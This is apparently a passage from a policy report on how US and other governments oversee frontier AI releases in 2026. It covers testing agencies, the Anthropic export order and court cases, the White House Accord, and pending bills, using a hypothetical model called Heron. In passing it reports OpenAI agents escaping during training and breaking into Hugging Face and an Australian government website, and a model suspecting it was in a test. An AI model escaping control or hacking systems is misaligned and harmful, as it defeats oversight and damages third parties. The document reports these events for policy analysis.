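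CAISI's position has changed too. It was the government's best-known tester of AI models and had agreements with developers, including Anthropic, to examine models before release. The June order doesn't name CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent department a consulting role and leaves the key decision to the NSA. CAISI still tests models but has stopped publishing its reports.

Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so readers could allow for the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation. Nobody outside the US government can make such allowances for an unpublished American test. American agencies now also test models before the British institute does, so the institute, which still publishes its results, may have less time to influence a launch.

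In December it emerged that the government had gone beyond testing and asked AI laboratories to pause some of their research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked for the pause partly because it feared China would steal the work. It is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat.

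VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or say who supplied the information, so his report is weak evidence for such a large claim. He calls the government's approach to encryption smart and proactive. Secrecy is easy to defend there, because a public warning about a specific flaw would tell criminals where to look.

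If VandeHei's account is right, outsiders can no longer assume that a company that delays a model has done so by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the autumn and gave their own reasons. Nothing in the account shows that the NSA was behind those decisions.

### The Pentagon and the courts

Critics who fear political abuse usually cite an earlier dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department cancelled a $200 million deal in January, according to Mint. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, and signed a similar deal with OpenAI.

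On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. The judge found that it rested on no credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government during the contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the court called it "unlawful retaliation".

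A month later a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. The panel found that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk. That concern is plausible for a military that depends on a supplier's software. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

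Neither case was about releasing a model, and in the Pentagon dispute the government was punishing a company for placing too many limits on its AI rather than too few. Still, the California ruling shows that officials can invoke security against a company that has annoyed them. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use a role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

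### Was the June order an abuse of power?

Some officials' comments suggest that Anthropic's manner counted against it. "They screwed us," one told Axios. Another source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the dispute, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the order on the company's reaction to the warning. How seriously a company takes a warning is relevant to how dangerous its product is. But if officials base their decisions on tone, a more polite developer could keep selling an equally risky model.

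Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The evidence since then fits haste better than hostility towards Anthropic. The White House denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and had been trying to repair relations with the company. It lifted the order after 18 days. It also asked OpenAI, which had just taken over work the Pentagon once gave to Anthropic, to hold back a model. A personal motive is still possible, and it is very hard to disprove because the order came without written reasons.

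As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown, which makes its warning more credible. This is also a rare case of a cloud company using its influence to urge caution. But Amazon builds its own AI models, and so may some of the other callers. If a few phone calls can get a product withdrawn overnight, a competitor will eventually make them in bad faith.

The intervention's great strength was speed. The government removed a frontier model from the market about a day after hearing of a possible danger, whereas California took four months to sue OpenAI over its escaped agents. A government that can act this fast could stop a truly dangerous hosted model before it did much harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports letting governments block unsafe releases, provided that the legal process is transparent, fair and "grounded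 in technical facts".

Officials could have met those conditions and still acted almost as quickly. They could have taken Fable down on Friday night, sent Anthropic the evidence on Saturday, and let the order lapse after a week unless they justified it in writing. California's proposed shutdown power, which a developer could ask a judge to suspend, would work somewhat like this. A right to sue helps much less by itself. The first ruling on the Pentagon's designations came months after the dispute began, and a release order like the one in June would have ended by then.

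## Washington's choice in late 2026: a voluntary accord or a release law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The same day, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill that would have given officials access to frontier models before their release. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that talks on a broader Senate bill had also stalled. For now, the main national safeguards for release decisions are the accord and the voluntary testing scheme that Trump ordered in June.

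### What the six companies signed

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

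1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team. Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

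The first layer responds to the summer's incidents with AI agents. It covers release and also training, the stage when OpenAI's agents escaped.

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

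| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

No date says when the auditors must finish.

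The companies largely wrote the accord themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. He discussed concerns about AI regulation there with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives and Huang helped to recruit them, NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reported. The accord commits these companies to too little. As with OpenAI's June proposal, that is a better complaint than regulatory capture, because the accord puts no burden on smaller competitors.

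### What the accord leaves out

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon, has signed the accord and plans to release Heron on 1 June. In May its auditor reports that the safeguards don't work. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but the four layers don't require the company to delay the release or specify who decides if the committee and the chief executive disagree. If the company releases Heron anyway, it faces no penalty under the accord. The public may never hear about the warning, because the companies didn't promise to publish what their auditors find.

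Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A broken promise could still have legal consequences, since American law forbids companies to deceive consumers. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned might well lose a deception case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's internal controls weren't "robust".

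Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common auditor or test method. Auditors will assess whether each company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. This resembles the compliance audit in Illinois's new law, except that no state attorney general can sue.

The accord's fourth layer is weaker than OpenAI's existing 2025 agreement with California, which gives a safety committee the power to halt a release. AP noted that companies were already taking some of the accord's other steps. The accord may change more at companies without such a committee.

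Outside experts disagreed about the approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should trust companies so much to police themselves after the recent hacks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, because the public suffers the harm from their unsafe decisions. His objection is the externality argument again, and the accord does not make companies pay for harm to outsiders.

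The task force, which began work in October, adds some pressure. It told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies have reason to heed the warning, because in June the same administration used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market. The accord therefore probably has more force than its text suggests, but companies can't know in advance what would trigger a penalty or what the penalty would be.

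### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House has relied on voluntary promises before. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release with outside help, share information about risks, protect model weights, and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits.

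In the 2025 study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

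The study shows that two years after the promises, outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept them. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because it may guard its weights well and say little about how, which is sensible up to a point. The average is also a poor guide to how the leading laboratories behaved, since the 16 companies included some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, that don't build frontier models.

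The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding auditors and board committees, and by covering models that hack other systems. It is weaker on releases because the companies no longer promise specifically to test a model before releasing it or to publish a report about it. Fewer companies also signed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Anyone scoring the new accord will have to rely heavily on the reports that state laws require.

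### Access 45 days before release

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A few would directly affect a release like Heron's.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give the government access to a frontier model 45 days before its release and to report incidents. Heron's developer would have to provide access by 17 April.

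An earlier bill from Sen. Mark Warner, dated July, would have required 21 days' access for the NSA, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. A July bill text published by Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. That definition would include small but dangerous models that fall below the computing thresholds in state law. But someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law applied to it.

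With 45 days, officials could discover Heron's biological knowledge while the company still held every copy. This would matter most for a model whose weights the company planned to publish. But companies often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. If Heron's developer retrained it in May, officials would have spent weeks testing a version that nobody would use. Either the company would have to freeze the model in April, which would make the wait more expensive, or officials would have to repeat some of their tests.

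Officials with access who found a serious danger on day 40 would still need a separate legal power, or the company's cooperation, to stop the release.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and was negotiating a different bill at the time.

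### A shutdown switch

In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend it or shut it down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a shutdown-switch bill in the Senate.

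A shutdown law wouldn't delay Heron's release if the company could switch the model off afterwards. The law would add little for hosted models, since the company already controls the computers they run on. In June, for example, Anthropic cut off users' access to Fable 5 within hours. Developers of models with public weights might be unable to comply, because they can't switch off other people's copies. Depending on its wording, the law could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

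A switch also helps only if monitoring detects the problem in time. When OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network in July, its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for six days.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It develops one part of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

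Like the state laws, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending would cover many rich start-ups that California's revenue test misses. But a company has to meet both conditions, so a lab with billions from investors but no revenue would still escape the heavier duties.

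If Heron's developer is very large, it would have four main duties:

- Publish a safety framework that meets minimum requirements written by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.
- Hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework, on terms much like those in Illinois.
- Hire a verification organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.
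- Publish a report on Heron by the day of release.

The verifier would carry out the adequacy review that Illinois and California have so far avoided. The bill also sets a safety threshold, requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is.

This standard could allow the release of a very useful model that carries a lot of avoidable risk. In the liability example, a $0.4 billion safeguard would have cut the expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. If the public could expect $8 billion of benefits, the release would pass without the safeguard. The under secretary could reduce this problem by writing stricter detailed rules.

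None of these duties would require the company to delay Heron's launch. The verifier has to report at least every six months, so its reports might come in March and September, on either side of the launch. But if it learned in May about Heron's biological knowledge and concluded that its March approval no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the company and the government. If it thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have at most 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.

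### The secretary's power to suspend a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act defines catastrophic risk roughly as California's SB 53 does, as a danger to more than 50 people or a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage.

If the secretary served a provisional order on Heron's developer on 1 June, events could go like this:

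1. The order takes effect at once. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing.
2. The company asks for a hearing on 2 June.
3. The secretary must decide by 2 July, and has to show the company the information behind the order.
4. The order lapses on 9 July unless the secretary replaces it with a final order that gives written findings. (If the company never asks for a hearing, the provisional order lasts up to 45 days.)
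5. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

This would be a clear improvement on June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter that didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The main weakness is that, in the early stage, the secretary or an official the secretary chooses hears the objection to the secretary's own order, and no court can review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. An order as short as the 18-day one against Anthropic would probably never reach a judge.

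The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export law for that purpose. They could still try to cite another reason, such as Chinese access, and a judge would have to decide whether it was genuine.

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is more than the roughly $8 million Heron's developer earns a day, but only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. The criminal penalty would matter more than the fine to the richest companies, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

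Industry objected mostly to the audits in the sponsors' earlier draft. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice worried that an "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, ArcaMax reported. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting companies impose security rules on auditors and verifiers and remove secrets from public reports. But the verifier would still see the full records, and officials could demand the unredacted assessment. Without that access, they would have to rely on what the company chose to show them.

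### A duty of care in the Senate

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach in September. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was meeting a duty of care, meaning that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its models, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release.

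A duty of care would handle the $0.4 billion safeguard better than the FRONTIER Act's test, because a company that declined such a cheap and effective precaution would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably. But the negotiators hadn't defined "reasonable", a word that critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 had also objected to.

Heron's release could depend on whether officials or the company had to go to court first. If officials needed a judge's approval to block a release, the company could launch on 1 June unless the judge acted before then. If officials could issue the order themselves and leave the company to sue, Heron would stay off the market until the company won. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies better against abuse, while letting officials act first protects the public better against an irreversible launch. As a compromise, a judge could issue a temporary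 order blocking the release for a few days.

Warner, who was still reviewing the bill, called it well-intentioned but complained that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Trump suggested no new law was needed. By 29 September it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election.

| Proposal | What it would mean for Heron | Where it stood |
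|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor and a board committee review the safeguards; the company decides | Signed, voluntary |
| Warner's bill | Officials get access by 17 April | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
| House shutdown bill | The company must be able to switch Heron off | Introduced in July, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | A verifier judges the safeguards; the secretary can suspend Heron if catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in July, not enacted |
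| Senate talks | The company may have to prove it took reasonable care; the government could seek to block the release | Stalled by 29 September |

### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Warner had wanted safety standards by the end of the year because public concern was at a "tipping point".

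Democrats won both houses in November, so in January Republicans will lose control of the committees that decide which bills advance. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, which removes one obstacle to a stronger bill. But any senator can still object to unanimous consent, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. A bill that Trump might sign will probably have to resemble something he has already accepted, and the accord says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

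### Would a release law help China?

Delaying releases would cause American companies to lose some ground to China, but how much depends on what the law delays. Opponents of regulation say that any restriction on these companies would give China the upper hand.

Suppose an American company releases a model every four months, and the best Chinese models are also about four months behind. Warner's bill would delay each release by 45 days. The company would still release a model every four months, because every launch would move by the same amount. Its lead in products on the market would shrink from about 120 days to 75 and stay there. Its researchers could keep working on the next model during the wait. The delay would hurt the company more if it needed revenue or user feedback from one model to build the next, and companies with large computing bills may well need the revenue.

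China also makes its own companies wait months for approval, and its AI industry has kept growing. This is only limited evidence that the American industry would keep growing under a release law, because a serious American test for biological or cyber dangers might take longer than China's tests of what a chatbot says, or affect more of a company's work.

The administration's conduct weakens the broadest form of the argument. Officials withdrew Anthropic's models in June partly because they feared Chinese access to them. A careless release can give an adversary a dangerous tool, so checks before release sometimes help the United States compete. Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can improve safety without losing the race, and he wants it to work with China and other countries against bad actors.

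The China argument is much stronger against a ban on development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to permanently ban American companies from developing superintelligence, which their summary defined to include systems that match human cognitive abilities. Unless China adopted a similar ban, its laboratories could carry on alone. A 45-day test or an emergency suspension carries far less of that risk.

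### Is it too early to legislate?

Mike Johnson said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, accepted that voters wanted guardrails but thought the guardrails would take a long time to work out. Their caution has some merit, because Congress rarely revisits a law quickly and a mistake in a technical definition can last for years.

The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, companies will be able to build dangerous models with fewer operations, so the law would probably cover less and less of the frontier unless Congress amended it.

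California's experience supports both sides. SB 53 had been in force for barely seven months when state officials decided that its definition of an incident didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers had guessed wrong about what the first big incident would look like. But they might have guessed wrong in 2027 too, and without SB 53 nobody would have known which words to fix. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

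Waiting also carries risk. Warner said in September, "We can't wait to have an incident," but a serious one had already happened two months earlier. Congress could make acting early less risky by starting with duties that are easy to change, such as access and incident reports, and by setting an expiry date for any power to block releases. Officials would then learn from real models before Congress decided whether to renew that power.

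### Is existing law enough?

Trump said in September that the government already had adequate legal tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Two events in 2026 offer some support for this claim. Officials used export law to remove a model from the market in a day, and California sued OpenAI under laws that apply to any business.

But both cases show the limits of existing law. No court has ruled on whether the export order was lawful, and California sued four months after the attack. Existing law did not require the company in either case to let officials examine a model beforehand. It also applies mainly after someone has been harmed, and lawsuits work worst for the largest and least traceable harms.

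How officials have used their powers is another problem. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the administration's oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque. Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration on this in August. They were political opponents, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar complaints about the events of June. Even companies that dislike regulation might reasonably prefer a law that sets deadlines and requires written reasons to a phone call from the White House.

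### Federal override of state laws

From January 2027, a company that loses control of a model may have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. It will also have to follow three slightly different sets of rules about frameworks. Companies are right that one national rule would be simpler, but the three laws are so similar that one careful framework should satisfy most of their requirements. The extra paperwork is a modest expense for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, so the stronger argument for a national rule is that states might later demand incompatible tests or safeguards.

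The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bar would apply to laws already in force. The sponsors' earlier draft would not have overridden those laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

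States would keep laws that apply to every business, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. They could still protect children from AI and decide which systems their own governments buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

Oddly, the bill might leave room for the strictest state rules. It would override any state requirement that a company get an outside body's approval before a release. But a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, isn't about disclosure, audits or reports, so a state could argue that it survives. A company would reply that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme. If Congress wants one national rule for releases, it should say so clearly.

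Whether overriding state laws is worthwhile depends on what replaces them. The FRONTIER Act offers more than any of them, including licensed verifiers and a power to suspend a model. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws on certain risks but hadn't settled what the federal government could do instead. A weak federal law with a broad override could leave the public less protected than it is now.

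States have also acted faster than Congress. California's governor accelerated the state's rules on auditors within two months of learning about the Hugging Face attack, while Congress left for the election without passing any of these bills. If the federal rule later proved too weak, states couldn't strengthen it. As a compromise, Congress could set a national minimum and a single place to report incidents, and let states add stricter duties. Companies would still complain about differences between states' rules.

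### The Manchester Compact

An American law would do little about a model that a foreign company develops and releases elsewhere. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. It plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

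The G20 works by consensus and can't fine a company or block a release. A text that both Washington and Beijing accept will probably be vague, and it could resemble the White House Accord, with governments making the promises instead of companies.

The compact could help most with disclosure. Australia learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government websites in June. If governments agreed to pass serious incident reports on to the countries affected, those countries would no longer have to wait for a company to tell them about an incident it had already reported at home. This would require little agreement about how dangerous AI is, though the secrecy around American testing suggests that governments may be reluctant to share much.

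Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. That order seems wrong if the aim is to influence releases soon. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch but had no power to delay it, and a statement of common principles wouldn't give the institute that power.
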